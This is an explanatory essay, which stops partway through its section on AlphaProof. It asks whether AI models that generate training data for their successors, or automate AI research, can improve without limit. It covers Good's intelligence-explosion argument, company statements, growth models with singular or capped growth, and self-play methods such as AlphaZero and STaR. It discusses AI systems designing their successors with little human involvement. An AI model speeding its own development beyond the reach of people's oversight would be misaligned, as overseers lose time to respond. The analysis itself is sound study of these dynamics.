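# Can AI systems that generate training data for their successors improve without limit?

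## The claim and the terms needed to follow it

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text. At first, people wrote nearly all of that text, but earlier models now write some of it. A better model might write better training text, which might then produce an even better model. Some researchers and AI companies expect this feedback to greatly speed up progress, while others expect it to fade after a few rounds.

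Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a competition problem that asks how many positive whole numbers below 1,000 are divisible by neither 3 nor 7. Five solutions subtract the 333 multiples of 3 and the 142 multiples of 7 from 999 and get 524, which is wrong because the 47 multiples of 21 have been subtracted twice. One solution contains an arithmetic error. The other two add the 47 back and get the right answer, 571. A short program checks each result against an answer key and keeps only these two. The developers repeat this for many thousands of other problems, then train a new model on the solutions that passed. The new model corrects for the overlap more often on this problem, and may do so on similar ones. The developers can then give it problems that the old model got wrong in all eight attempts, and use its correct solutions to train the next model.

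This is a data loop, in which a model generates outputs, a check selects among them, a successor trains on the selection, and the process repeats. A round is one pass through the loop, from generating outputs to training the successor. People supplied the problems and the answer key, but nobody had to write out solutions by hand.

### The parts of a round

A language model is a neural network whose billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine what text it produces. Training means changing the weights. In pretraining, the first stage, developers adjust them so that the model gets better at predicting the next fragment of text in an enormous collection. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any passage and has learned a good deal of mathematics, but has not yet been trained to prefer correct solutions to plausible wrong ones.

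Reinforcement learning, or RL, usually comes afterwards. The model makes attempts, each attempt receives a score, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This cycle repeats many times within one training run. An RL environment is a simulated task with built-in scoring, such as a broken program with tests that a repaired version must pass. Developers can also collect the successful attempts and train a different model to imitate them, as in the example above.

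Synthetic data is training data produced by a model rather than written by people or recorded by instruments. The two correct solutions would be synthetic data, and so would the six wrong ones if someone trained on them, so data can be synthetic whether it is good or bad. Its quality depends on the verifier, which is anything used to decide whether to keep an output, such as an answer key, a software test, a program that checks formal proofs line by line, another model or a person. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, uses "verifier" only for checkers with a guarantee of soundness and calls the others judges. It also includes an evaluator in its definition of self-improvement. A system improves itself when it helps to produce a better version of itself or its outputs, and the evaluator defines "better", so the same loop would improve something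 else if the evaluator were different.

Compute is computing power. Each round uses it to generate attempts, many of which are discarded, and to train the successor. Developers need more of it to experiment with new training methods.

### Where the claim comes from

The older of the claim's two sources is an argument by the statistician I. J. Good, which predates language models by half a century. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that people could have a good enough machine design a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. The well-known version appeared in a 1965 article, where Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people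 can, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

"Unquestionably" is too strong for the premises. If such a machine is possible, a better one could come after it, but the premises don't establish how much better it would be or how long it would take to build. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism directly, arguing that the explosion may not happen if improvements become harder to find as the easy ones run out, or if some scarce input holds the process back.

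The other source is a comment that Gwern Branwen, an independent writer known as Gwern, posted in an online discussion. OpenAI had recently released o1, a model that writes out long working before it answers, and had announced a stronger successor, o3. Customers could pay for o1 to think longer and give a better answer, but Gwern argued that much of the purpose of such a model was "not to deploy it, but to generate training data for the next model". Willison (2025), a software developer with a widely read weblog, quoted the comment on 16 January 2025. On this view, every problem that o1 solves becomes a training example for o3. If o1 tries wrong approaches before it finds the answer, the developers can cut them and train the next model on only the steps that lead to the answer.

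Gwern also expected this data to be good, because a model that searches among many possible solutions, even briefly, can match a model hundreds or thousands of times larger that answers at once. A lab can therefore train today on data as good as a far larger future model would produce. Gwern argued that searching longer with the same model soon stops being worthwhile, so the lab has to use the results to train a smarter model, which then searches better. A lab might keep its strongest model off the market for this work and sell small, cheap models trained on its output.

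The best-known lines of Gwern's comment leave out a caveat. Gwern did not think OpenAI had built, or was about to build, artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. Nobody had yet shown "far transfer", which is improvement on tasks quite unlike the training tasks. Until someone did, o1-style training might turn out to be "one weird trick" that raises benchmark scores once, after which progress returns to its ordinary pace. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that turned base models into usable assistants, had followed that pattern. Gwern was trying to work out what OpenAI's staff believed, without endorsing it. In a separate essay on models that train on the output of other models, Gwern called the practice potentially "a very good thing", because there is no sharp line between it and the kind of reinforcement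 learning behind AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself.

### The data loop and the research loop

Gwern described a process in which the training method can stay the same while the data improve, whereas Good described machines redesigning machines. Today's counterpart to Good's idea is the research loop, in which AI also improves the algorithms, code and experiments used to build its successors. Chen and colleagues divide the literature the same way. They put training on self-generated data in one category, where the quality of the self-generated signal limits improvement, and automated AI research in another, where improvement compounds across systems.

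The economic model by Cunningham and colleagues describes the research loop. In its central feedback, gains in algorithmic efficiency (how little training compute a given level of ability requires) make AI more capable, and more capable AI leads to the discovery of still better algorithms. Data enter only in an extended version, as one of several inputs that might run short.

An objection can therefore apply to one loop but not the other. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Tom Davidson considers the objection that today's models would need millions of recorded examples of every job before they could do it. He accepts that current algorithms need that much data, but replies that the research loop could discover a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does. If he is right, a shortage of examples need not stop the research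 loop. It is just as conceivable that a data loop could work very well in mathematics for years without any model inventing a useful training method.

In practice the loops improve each other. Models that do research can write new tests and RL environments for the data loop, and training on programming tasks in the data loop produces a better research assistant. Gwern also combined the loops in the comment, guessing that OpenAI staff might believe repeated training on solved problems would soon produce a model able to automate AI research and "finish off the rest".

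### What the companies have said

OpenAI described something close to a data loop when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. According to a transcript of the event, Coconote's *GPT-5 Launch Summary*, the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck said that the company had used o3 to write a synthetic curriculum that taught GPT-5 complex topics better than raw web text could. He said that the aim was the right kind of data, not just more of it, and that the exchange between generations of models "foreshadows a recursive self-improvement loop". PYMNTS's *OpenAI's New GPT-5 Can Write Software on Demand* repeated the claim that o3 had generated training data for GPT-5. Gwern had guessed something similar seven months earlier. Bubeck did not explain how OpenAI checked o3's lessons or how much of GPT-5's improvement came from them, and by saying "foreshadows" he placed the loop in the future.

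Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, announced a more sweeping plan in 2025. The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"* reported that Grok would rewrite the body of human knowledge, filling gaps and deleting errors, and that xAI would then retrain Grok on the result. Grok would both write the data and judge what counts as an error, with no independent verifier.

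The statements of 2026 mostly concern the research loop. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, extrapolates from the growing share of development work that the company hands to its Claude models. If the trend continues far enough and there is enough compute, it points to a system that designs and develops its own successor without people. Anthropic adds that "we are not there yet" and that the outcome is not inevitable. Its co-founder Jack Clark had already estimated a better than 60% chance that a model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote that internal results led him to strongly expect that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. He meant this partly as a warning, and he called for slowdowns until the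 industry has shared safety standards.

Neither company describes a research loop that runs without people. OpenAI said in a September post that its staff still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Fortune (2026) reported from the same post that people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took AI agents four to eight hours.

### Improving, speeding up and having no limit

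The phrase "recursive self-improvement" doesn't distinguish between these statements. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has published a note on how differently people use it. Some mean any feedback from capable models to better models. Others reserve the phrase for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for fully autonomous AI development. Leaving autonomy aside, three claims about the feedback loop's effect need separating.

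**The loop improves models.** This requires only that a successor beats its predecessor at something because of data or research the predecessor supplied. The model that learned to add back the 47 multiples of 21 would qualify. Bubeck's remark about GPT-5 is a claim of this kind.

**The loop speeds itself up.** In this version of the claim, each round must bring a larger proportional gain than the last, or the same gain sooner, because the better model makes the next round more productive. Moving faster by buying twice as many chips does not count. Cunningham and colleagues include this condition in their term "self-sustaining acceleration", which means that AI systems suffice to accelerate progress with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Anthropic came close to this claim in a November 2026 video for prospective investors, when it was about to sell shares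 (transcribed in Willison 2026). The video concerns "compute multipliers", discoveries that reduce the compute needed for training. With a fourfold multiplier, 25 units of compute train a model that used to need 100. Anthropic's forecast is about the research loop: it believes Claude will come to find these multipliers entirely by itself, so that their number grows "faster and faster".

The claim that **the loop has no limit** has a weaker and a stronger version. In the weaker version, ability eventually passes any given level, however slowly. The stronger version is what Cunningham and colleagues define as an intelligence explosion, in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

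None of these claims implies the next. Gains of 10 points, then 5, then 2.5 and so on improve the model in every round but never add up to more than 20. Steady gains of 10 points eventually pass any level but never speed up. A loop could also accelerate for several years and then stall for lack of chips. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this, and think even a temporary acceleration would be notable. A rise in test scores from one model to the next is therefore, on its own, evidence only of improvement. In the statements above, no company claims that growth will be unlimited. Anthropic describes a future in which its rising curves flatten out, though it considers that unlikely.

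### The main objections

Most of the objections apply to a particular step of the round. At the generation step, the model can pass on only the solutions it finds, so selecting among them may make existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. At the checking step, mathematics and code can be tested easily and fairly reliably, but a book summary or history essay has no answer key, and any errors the verifier misses go into the training data. If developers skip the check and train each model on the unfiltered output of the previous one, the models lose variety and accuracy, which researchers call model collapse. Skills that a successor gains on checkable tasks may not carry over to the other things people want it to do.

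Other objections concern what happens over many rounds. The easy improvements may come first, so that each round adds less than the one before. Davidson, who doubts that data problems will stop an explosion, concedes that better data will be harder to make once models surpass the best human experts, because there will be no better human work to draw on. Every round also uses compute, and the supply of chips and electricity may not keep up. The research loop could avoid some of these problems by changing the training method, but its experiments also need compute, and AI systems may continue to lack the judgement to choose which ones are worth running.

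## What makes growth run away, level off or stay steady

Suppose each round of a data loop makes the new model 20% better than the last, on some scale of ability. After ten rounds, ability is about 6.2 times its starting level. If the gain instead halves every round, from 20% to 10% to 5%, ability levels off about 46% above its start, however many rounds are run. If the gain rises by ten percentage points a round, from 20% to 30% to 40%, ability reaches about 128 times its starting level after ten rounds. All three loops have feedback, since each model helps to make a better one, but whether growth runs away depends on how the gain changes from round to round and how long the rounds take.

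Growth can also be unlimited but too slow to be useful. If the gain in each round is 20% divided by the round number (20%, then 10%, then about 6.7%), ability eventually passes every level. It doubles after 21 rounds, but a tenfold increase takes about 65,000 rounds, which is more than 5,000 years at one round a month.

### The growth equation

Economists usually treat improvement as continuous and write the feedback as dA/dt = kA^r, where A is ability, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent r, which economists call an elasticity, sets the strength of the feedback. When A rises by 1%, the speed of improvement rises by about r%.

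If r is 1, ability grows by the same percentage every year, which is exponential growth. If r is between 0 and 1, the percentage falls as ability rises, but ability still eventually passes every level. If r is above 1, the percentage keeps rising, and ability becomes infinite at a definite date. This is singular growth, the stronger of the two meanings of "no limit".

The table compares five values of r. In each case, ability starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of 20% a year.

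| r | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 4 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 6.2 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | about 22,000 |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 9.3 | infinite |
| 2 | infinite | – | – |

For the first five years, the curves for 0.9, 1 and 1.1 stay within about 11% of each other. They would be hard to tell apart with noisy tests of AI progress over that period, even though the 0.9 curve is slowing in percentage terms and the 1.1 curve is heading to infinity.

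None of the five curves levels off. Cunningham and colleagues describe growth with an elasticity below 1 as "fizzling out", but in this equation A keeps growing, only at a falling percentage rate. A plateau requires another term that counteracts growth. In the simplest version, dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, the subtracted term is negligible while A is small, so the curve looks exponential at first. When A reaches K, the term cancels growth entirely.

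Many things could set such a ceiling in practice. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lists the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network and a lack of training data in some fields. He adds that a loop might stall before reaching any of these limits because of defects in the AI that started it. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. If a model predicts infinite growth by some date, it must stop fitting before then. It can still be a good model until it stops fitting, just as exponential growth is a good model of a young population that will later run out of food.

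### Rounds take time

The continuous equation assumes that every improvement feeds back immediately. In a real loop, a better model contributes nothing to its successor until someone has trained and deployed it. Ord compares this with a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to return, so the howl grows in steps. A continuous equation describes steps that short well enough, but the steps in AI development can last months or years.

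Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time, and much of the paper is about what happens when that time cannot shrink. If every round adds the square of current ability, ability starting at 1 goes to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The matching continuous equation, dA/dt = A², would reach infinity by the end of the first round. A loop with separate rounds never does, because only a finite number of rounds can finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. This holds for any rule that turns current ability into a finite gain, however fast the gain grows with ability.

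Growth like this is doubly exponential, meaning that the number of digits roughly doubles every round, whereas in ordinary exponential growth it rises at a steady rate. Doubly exponential growth is faster than any exponential, but it does not reach infinity in a finite time.

The continuous equation leaves almost no room for growth that is faster than exponential but never singular, because any r above 1, even 1.001, makes A infinite in finite time. To find such a case, Ord replaces A^r with a general function f(A) and adds up the time needed for each small increase in A. If the total time for A to reach infinity is finite, growth is singular. With dA/dt = A log A, the total is infinite and growth is doubly exponential. This could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity rose in proportion to the logarithm of that number. Ord grants that the conditions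 for this are narrow, and that a little duplicated work could break them. The conditions are no longer narrow when each round takes a fixed time, because any loop whose percentage gains rise without limit as ability rises will then grow faster than exponentially without becoming singular.

Ord proves that when rounds get shorter, growth is singular if and only if the generation times of all the rounds add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. If both conditions hold, infinitely many rounds finish by a certain date, and their combined gains take ability past every level. If the times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds fit before any date. If the gains have a finite total, ability has a ceiling.

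If either condition fails, the other can't make up for it. If the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on, the total time grows without limit, though very slowly. Growth is then not singular, even if each round multiplies A by 2 to the power of A. But if the rounds shorten slightly faster, with round n taking 1/n^1.01 years, all of them together take a little over 100 years. Growth is then singular even if round n adds only 1/n to ability, so that each gain is smaller than the last.

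This is why Ord calls the generation time a neglected quantity. People more often quote a doubling time, which combines the length of a round with the size of its gain. If the gains grow fast enough, the doubling time can fall towards zero while every round still takes six months, but such a loop cannot reach infinity in a finite time. Monthly gains that rise by 10 percentage points each month, from 10% to 20% to 30% and so on, would be alarming and would multiply ability about 310 times in a year, but they would not show that growth was heading for infinity in a finite time.

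### Solomonoff's shrinking doublings

The best-known example of a loop that does meet both conditions comes from Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher. In Ord's simplified version, AI systems design the next generation of the computers they run on. The first doubling in computer speed takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so after four years there would have been infinitely many doublings.

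The trouble with this is that the later doublings would have to be very short. The tenth would take about a day and a half, and the twentieth two minutes. In those two minutes, the AI systems would have to design a new generation of chips, and factories would have to make and install them.

Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) used more modest figures and a slightly different mechanism. Computing power per dollar would double every four years if the research community stayed at its human size. Spending on AI systems that do research would enlarge the community, which would then improve computers faster and make those systems cheaper. If a year's spending at the starting price bought a tenth of the human community's capacity, the equations reached infinity after about 11 years. With ten times that amount, they reached it in under five years, and with a tenth of that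 amount, in a little over 21.

Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally. He wrote that infinities of this kind usually indicate that the equations are breaking down, and that the assumption most likely to fail was the steady fall in the cost of computing, which had so far depended on radically new technologies. But he thought it "very likely" that the scientific community would grow a hundredfold in those 11 years.

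### The floor under the generation time

For language models, training time is the obvious obstacle to ever-shorter rounds. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which its publisher describes as a rough research note, estimated that training a leading model takes about three months. It argues that this would slow an acceleration but not stop it, because developers can use algorithmic progress to train models faster. If a new algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model, they can train an equally good model in half the time instead of a better one in the same time. This works only if they can split the job among enough chips.

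The note's central estimate is that, ignoring training time, AI software would have to double in efficiency about five times for the pace of progress to double. Including training time raises this to six doublings, because one is used entirely to shorten training runs. Training causes a larger delay in a simple simulation from the same note. In the simulation, if research is fully automated and the first training run takes 100 days, software efficiency reaches infinity after about 16 months, compared with five months if new models needed no training. With a first run of 30 days, it takes ten months.

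Training only delays the infinity in that simulation because the simulation sets no minimum length for a training run. Ord expects there to be a minimum in practice. Some loops take only seconds, such as an agent rewriting its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. But the scaffold is a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, and improvements to it soon run out if the underlying model stays the same. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. Training runs for notable models have also lengthened by a factor of 1.2 a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field. This doesn't prove that runs can't shrink, since developers had good reasons to use their progress to train larger models, but the shortening that a singularity requires has not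 begun.

A floor rules out singular growth but still allows very fast growth. In the earlier example, the doublings take two years, one year, six months and three months. If three months is the shortest a doubling can take, ability multiplies 512 times in the first five years, compared with less than six times if every doubling took two years. After that it multiplies by 16 every year. Ord thinks a path like this is plausible, with progress starting at the pace human researchers can manage, speeding up while automation shortens the rounds, settling into a much faster exponential when the rounds can get no shorter, and flattening as ability nears its ceiling.

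Faster progress can be dangerous even if the growth curve keeps the same shape. If AI made research ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year, and governments and safety researchers would have a tenth of the time to respond. For most practical purposes, that matters more than whether the curve ever reaches infinity.

### Fast progress and self-amplifying progress

A loop can be fast while feeding little back into itself. To separate speed from feedback, *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research. It works much like an epidemic's reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects. An epidemic grows if that number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

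Burtsev's formula is R = χa/σ. The gain, a, is how much a small step up in AI's research ability would raise the productivity of later research if nothing got in the way. The fraction χ is how much of that gain survives testing, integration and training and reaches a successor. The hardening, σ, is how much harder further progress becomes after the same step. Suppose a step would raise research productivity by 10%, half of that gain reaches a successor, and the next improvement becomes 4% harder to find. R is then 5 divided by 4, or 1.25. If the next improvement becomes 8% harder to find, R is about 0.63.

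Suppose a lucky discovery puts a model four points ahead of where it would otherwise have been. When research is fast relative to the length of a development cycle, an R of 1.25 puts its successor about five points ahead and the model after that more than six. With an R of 0.63, the lead shrinks to two and a half points and then to about one and a half. Progress continues in both cases, but an improvement leads to a larger one only in the first.

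If improvements fed back with no delay and a, χ and σ stayed constant, Burtsev's model would reduce to the growth equation dA/dt = kA^r, with r equal to 1 + χa − σ. R would then be above 1 exactly when r is above 1.

Staff, money and chips do not appear in the formula for R. In the basic model, more of them makes gains arrive sooner but also uses up the easy improvements sooner, and the two effects cancel, leaving R unchanged. A company that doubles its research budget can therefore make rapid progress with R well below 1. When R has only just passed 1, the amplification is so slow that it looks like ordinary progress. The steepness of a test-score curve is thus poor evidence of whether AI is driving its own improvement. More compute could still raise R indirectly, for example by letting more of the AI's ideas get through testing.

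The length of the cycle also limits the rate of amplification. If R is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, a lead can grow by a factor of at most 2.25 a year, however much developers spend on research, unless they shorten the cycle or raise R. Ord's minimum generation time has a similar effect.

Burtsev runs the model with invented values to show how much the feedback could matter. Without feedback, AI reaches a first threshold, which Burtsev labels artificial general intelligence, after 24 years and a second, much higher one after 96. Burtsev based the 24-year figure on expert surveys and assumed the rest. Weak feedback, with R below 1 throughout, still brings the first threshold forward by about 2.7 years and the second by about 22. With the strongest feedback in the set, AI reaches the first threshold after four and a half years and the second less than six months later. The dates are worth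 little because nobody has measured a, χ or σ, but the comparison shows how feedback can bring a threshold forward by decades without becoming self-amplifying.

An R above 1 doesn't last forever either. In these runs, σ rises steeply as research nears the limit of what current methods can do, and R drops below 1 again. A new kind of architecture or training method could move that limit and start another burst. Sharing between laboratories also matters. If two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 on their own and each gain 0.4 from the other's discoveries, their combined R is 1.1, even though neither amplifies its own progress.

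### What A could measure

So far "ability" has been a number on an unspecified scale, and a 20% gain means nothing until someone specifies the scale. People can agree on which of two models is better and still disagree about how much better it is.

In chess, the same improvement can look linear, exponential or as if it is levelling off, depending on how it is measured. A lead of 400 Elo rating points gives a player odds of about 10 to 1 of beating the weaker player. If a program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 400 points every few years, its rating rises in a straight line. Its odds of winning grow exponentially, from even to 10 to 1, then 100 to 1 and 1,000 to 1. Its share of wins, ignoring draws, levels off as it goes from 50% to 91%, 99% and 99.9%.

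Tests of language models have the same problem. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) consider a task made of many steps, each of which the model must get right. A model that fails on 1% of steps has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. If it fails on 0.1%, that rises to about 693. Accuracy per step has improved by less than one percentage point, from 99% to 99.9%, while the length of a feasible task has grown tenfold. METR's time horizon measures task length. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time.

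The right description depends on what people want from the model. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers. One checks the AI's code every few hours and wants it to be correct at each check, so for her, improvement has to stop once the code is correct 100% of the time. The other wants to hand over the longest possible job, which has no such limit. A forecast that AI progress will or won't level off may only reflect which of these scales the forecaster chose.

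A singularity is harder to remove by changing the scale, though it can be done. Taking the logarithm of A turns exponential growth into a straight line, but if A goes to infinity on some date, so does its logarithm. Converting A to a scale with an upper limit does remove the singularity. Ord gives the example of the average time a machine runs before it makes a mistake. If that time goes to infinity, the machine has become perfectly reliable at a particular kind of task, but it could still be slow to learn, and other machines could still do harder things.

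A feedback loop requires that A make the next round better or quicker, but researchers define A differently. Many use computational efficiency, the amount of work a system does with a given amount of compute. This is easier to define than intelligence, but Ord points out that such a model describes an explosion in the quantity of AI labour, not in how intelligent each worker is. Burtsev uses the falling cost of completing a fixed set of research tasks to a fixed standard, and treats this as a local measure rather than a universal one. Cunningham and colleagues separate efficiency from capability, so in their model algorithms can keep improving at an accelerating rate while capability reaches a limit.

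Time horizons are less suited to this purpose, though they are among the most quoted measures of AI progress. They measure the length of the tasks a model can complete, not how quickly it works. Ord notes that a horizon could go to infinity without making the next generation arrive any sooner.

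## How a model can produce training data better than its usual output

If a model gets a problem right one time in four, a successor that learns to imitate its usual output should do no better. Developers get around this by letting the model try many times, or look many steps ahead, and training the successor only on what worked.

### Why an unselected sample teaches nothing

In the earlier problem about numbers divisible by neither 3 nor 7, two of the model's eight solutions reached the right answer, 571. Suppose the developers train the model on a very large number of its own solutions without checking them against the answer key, and a quarter of them reach 571. Imitation training makes a model's probabilities match the frequencies in its data, and here they already match before training starts.

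The training rule gives the same result. Training on an output x shifts the weights in the direction that raises log p(x), where p(x) is the probability the model gives to x. If the model generates the outputs itself, each x turns up with probability p(x), so the average shift is the sum of p(x)∇log p(x) over all possible outputs. This equals the sum of ∇p(x), which is how each output's probability changes with the weights. Probabilities always add up to 1, so these changes add up to zero, and the average shift is zero.

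A sample is finite, so it rarely matches the model's probabilities exactly. If three of eight solutions happen to be right, training on all eight makes the model slightly more accurate, and if only one is right, it makes the model slightly less accurate. These chance errors cancel out on average, but over many rounds they can build up into model collapse.

Chen and colleagues cite an apparent exception, in which a model got better at writing code by training on its own solutions without a verifier. But the developers had adjusted how often the model chose less likely words and blocked the least likely ones, so the solutions were not representative of its usual output. Blocking the least likely words is a crude form of selection, since it removes rare good ideas along with rare mistakes.

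### The odds of finding a correct answer

With the answer key back in place, the developers keep only the solutions that reach 571. The model wrote all of these training examples, but they are more accurate than its usual output, which was right only a quarter of the time. The extra information comes from the answer key. In the standard measure, a success with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of information, or 2 bits for a success rate of 25%, 4.3 bits for 5% and 13.3 bits for 0.01%. A success at 0.01% therefore provides about three times as much information as one at 5%, but takes 500 times as many tries to find.

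If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Researchers call this chance, averaged over a set of problems, pass@k.

| Success rate per try | Chance of at least one success in 64 tries | Tries needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96% | 14 |
| 1% | 47% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 6.2% | 693 |
| 0.01% | 0.6% | about 6,900 |

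If a model solves each of 1,000 problems 5% of the time, 64 tries per problem will produce at least one correct solution to about 962 of them. If it solves each problem only 0.01% of the time, the same number of tries will produce a correct solution to about six. Selecting the correct solutions can thus turn an unreliable ability into a large set of correct examples, but it yields almost nothing where the ability is close to absent.

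The loop can still reach harder problems if training on solved problems also helps the model with unsolved ones. If a round of training raises the model's success rate on a problem from 0.01% to 1% per attempt, the chance of solving it in the next 64 attempts rises from 0.6% to 47%. Researchers disagree about whether such gains continue round after round.

### Search and imitation in Hex

A search wastes less effort than independent tries because it builds on what earlier tries found instead of starting from scratch each time. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) turned search into a training method called expert iteration. They tested it on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges with a chain of stones.

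The method has two players. The apprentice is a neural network that looks at a position and names a move at once. The expert is a slow search that plays out thousands of possible continuations from the position, spends more of them on moves that are going well, and chooses the move it has explored most. A round goes as follows:

1. The apprentice plays against itself to produce a varied set of positions.
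2. The expert searches from each position and records its preferred moves.
3. A new apprentice trains to predict the expert's preferences without searching.
4. The new apprentice goes into the search, where it points the expert towards promising moves.

In Hex, a network trained on the choices of a plain search with 10,000 simulations per move became about as strong as the search, winning 87 of 162 games against it. When the researchers put this network inside the search, the combination won 97% of its games against the plain version. The network halved the speed of the search, but the gain in strength outweighed the lost speed, since giving the plain search twice as many simulations produced a win rate of only 56%.

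Anthony and colleagues point out that the gap between expert and apprentice limits the gain from each round. An apprentice that imitates its expert perfectly only becomes as good as that expert. Further progress depends on the search improving on the new apprentice, as it did on the old one.

### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

The best-known use of this idea is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. Earlier versions of AlphaGo first learned from thousands of human games. According to DeepMind (2017), which built it, AlphaGo Zero began with random moves, learned only by playing itself, and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated a world champion.

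*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a single network that gives a probability for every move and an estimate of who will win. In a three-day run, the program simulated 1,600 continuations before each move. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but looking ahead shows that it captures a large group of stones, and 1,100 of the 1,600 simulations explore it. The search then gives that move about 69%, and training pushes the network's probability from 10% towards 69%. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner, and training also pushes the forecasts the network made during the game towards that result.

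In a longer run of 40 days and 29 million games, the finished network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played the move it ranked highest, without search. With search, the same network reached 5,185. That gap corresponds to odds of roughly 200,000 to 1 in favour of the version with search. Even after 40 days of training to imitate search, the network alone produced far worse moves than it did with search. But it had learned a great deal, as its rating without search was within 90 points of that of the complete 2015 program, which used search and beat the European champion.

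The researchers also trained a network of the same design on human experts' moves. It predicted human moves better, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours. At least in Go, a program could produce better training data than human experts had.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) then applied a more general version, AlphaZero, to Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, training a separate network for each game and giving it only the rules. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, a champion chess program, AlphaZero lost no games. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because its network had learned which moves were worth examining.

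In AlphaGo Zero, a new network could generate training games only if it won 55% of its test games against the best network so far. AlphaZero also dropped this check and updated one network continuously. It still improved, so improvement did not depend on testing each successor before using it.

### Worked solutions in place of moves

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to language models. Their method needs many questions with known answers, but very few worked solutions. They showed a model, GPT-J, ten examples of step-by-step reasoning and asked it to reason through 9,741 multiple-choice questions about everyday life. They kept the reasoning that led to the right answer, trained the model on it, and had the improved model attempt the questions again. To avoid overfitting, they trained the original GPT-J on the newest collection of reasoning in each round, rather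 than continuing to train the improved model.

Questions the model got wrong added no training data, so the loop stalled once the model stopped solving new ones. To get past this, the researchers told the model the right answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. They then removed the hint and trained the model as if it had found the reasoning unaided. Explaining a known answer is usually easier than finding it, so this produced examples for problems the model had failed to solve without the hint.

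GPT-J answered 37% of new questions correctly when it reasoned from the ten examples, and 60% after training on the answers alone. The loop raised its accuracy to 69% without hints and 72.5% with them, close to the 73% that GPT-3, a model 30 times larger, scored after training on the answers. Hints made little difference in school mathematics, where the loop reached 10.1% without them and 10.7% with them.

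An experiment with addition shows how learning to solve easier problems can help a model solve harder ones. Without hints, the model generally did poorly on sums of a given length until it could do sums one digit shorter. With hints, it learned several lengths at once, and its accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round. The loop also requires a model with some initial ability. GPT-2, an older and weaker model, could not begin improving this way even on addition.

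Keeping any reasoning that reaches the right answer lets some bad reasoning through. On a question with five options, for example, a blind guess is right a fifth of the time. According to *EpiCaR* (2026), this kind of training also often harms calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right.

### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, combines a language model's knowledge of mathematics with AlphaZero's search. It writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) report that they first trained AlphaProof's network on code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs.

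The system also needed a supply of problems, because mathematics has no equivalent of Go's empty board, from which every game soon reaches positions nobody has seen. The team had another model translate about a million ordinary problems into Lean, often in several ways, which produced about 80 million formal statements. Many translations were wrong, but they were still usable because a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement that the system can try to prove or disprove.

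For each statement, AlphaProof chooses at random whether to try to prove or disprove it, then starts a search. The network suggests next steps and estimates how many remain, Lean carries out each step or rejects it, and the search concentrates on the most promising branches. Only the steps of complete proofs and disproofs go into the training data. About 90% of the examples in each training batch come from AlphaProof's own proofs and 10% from human ones.

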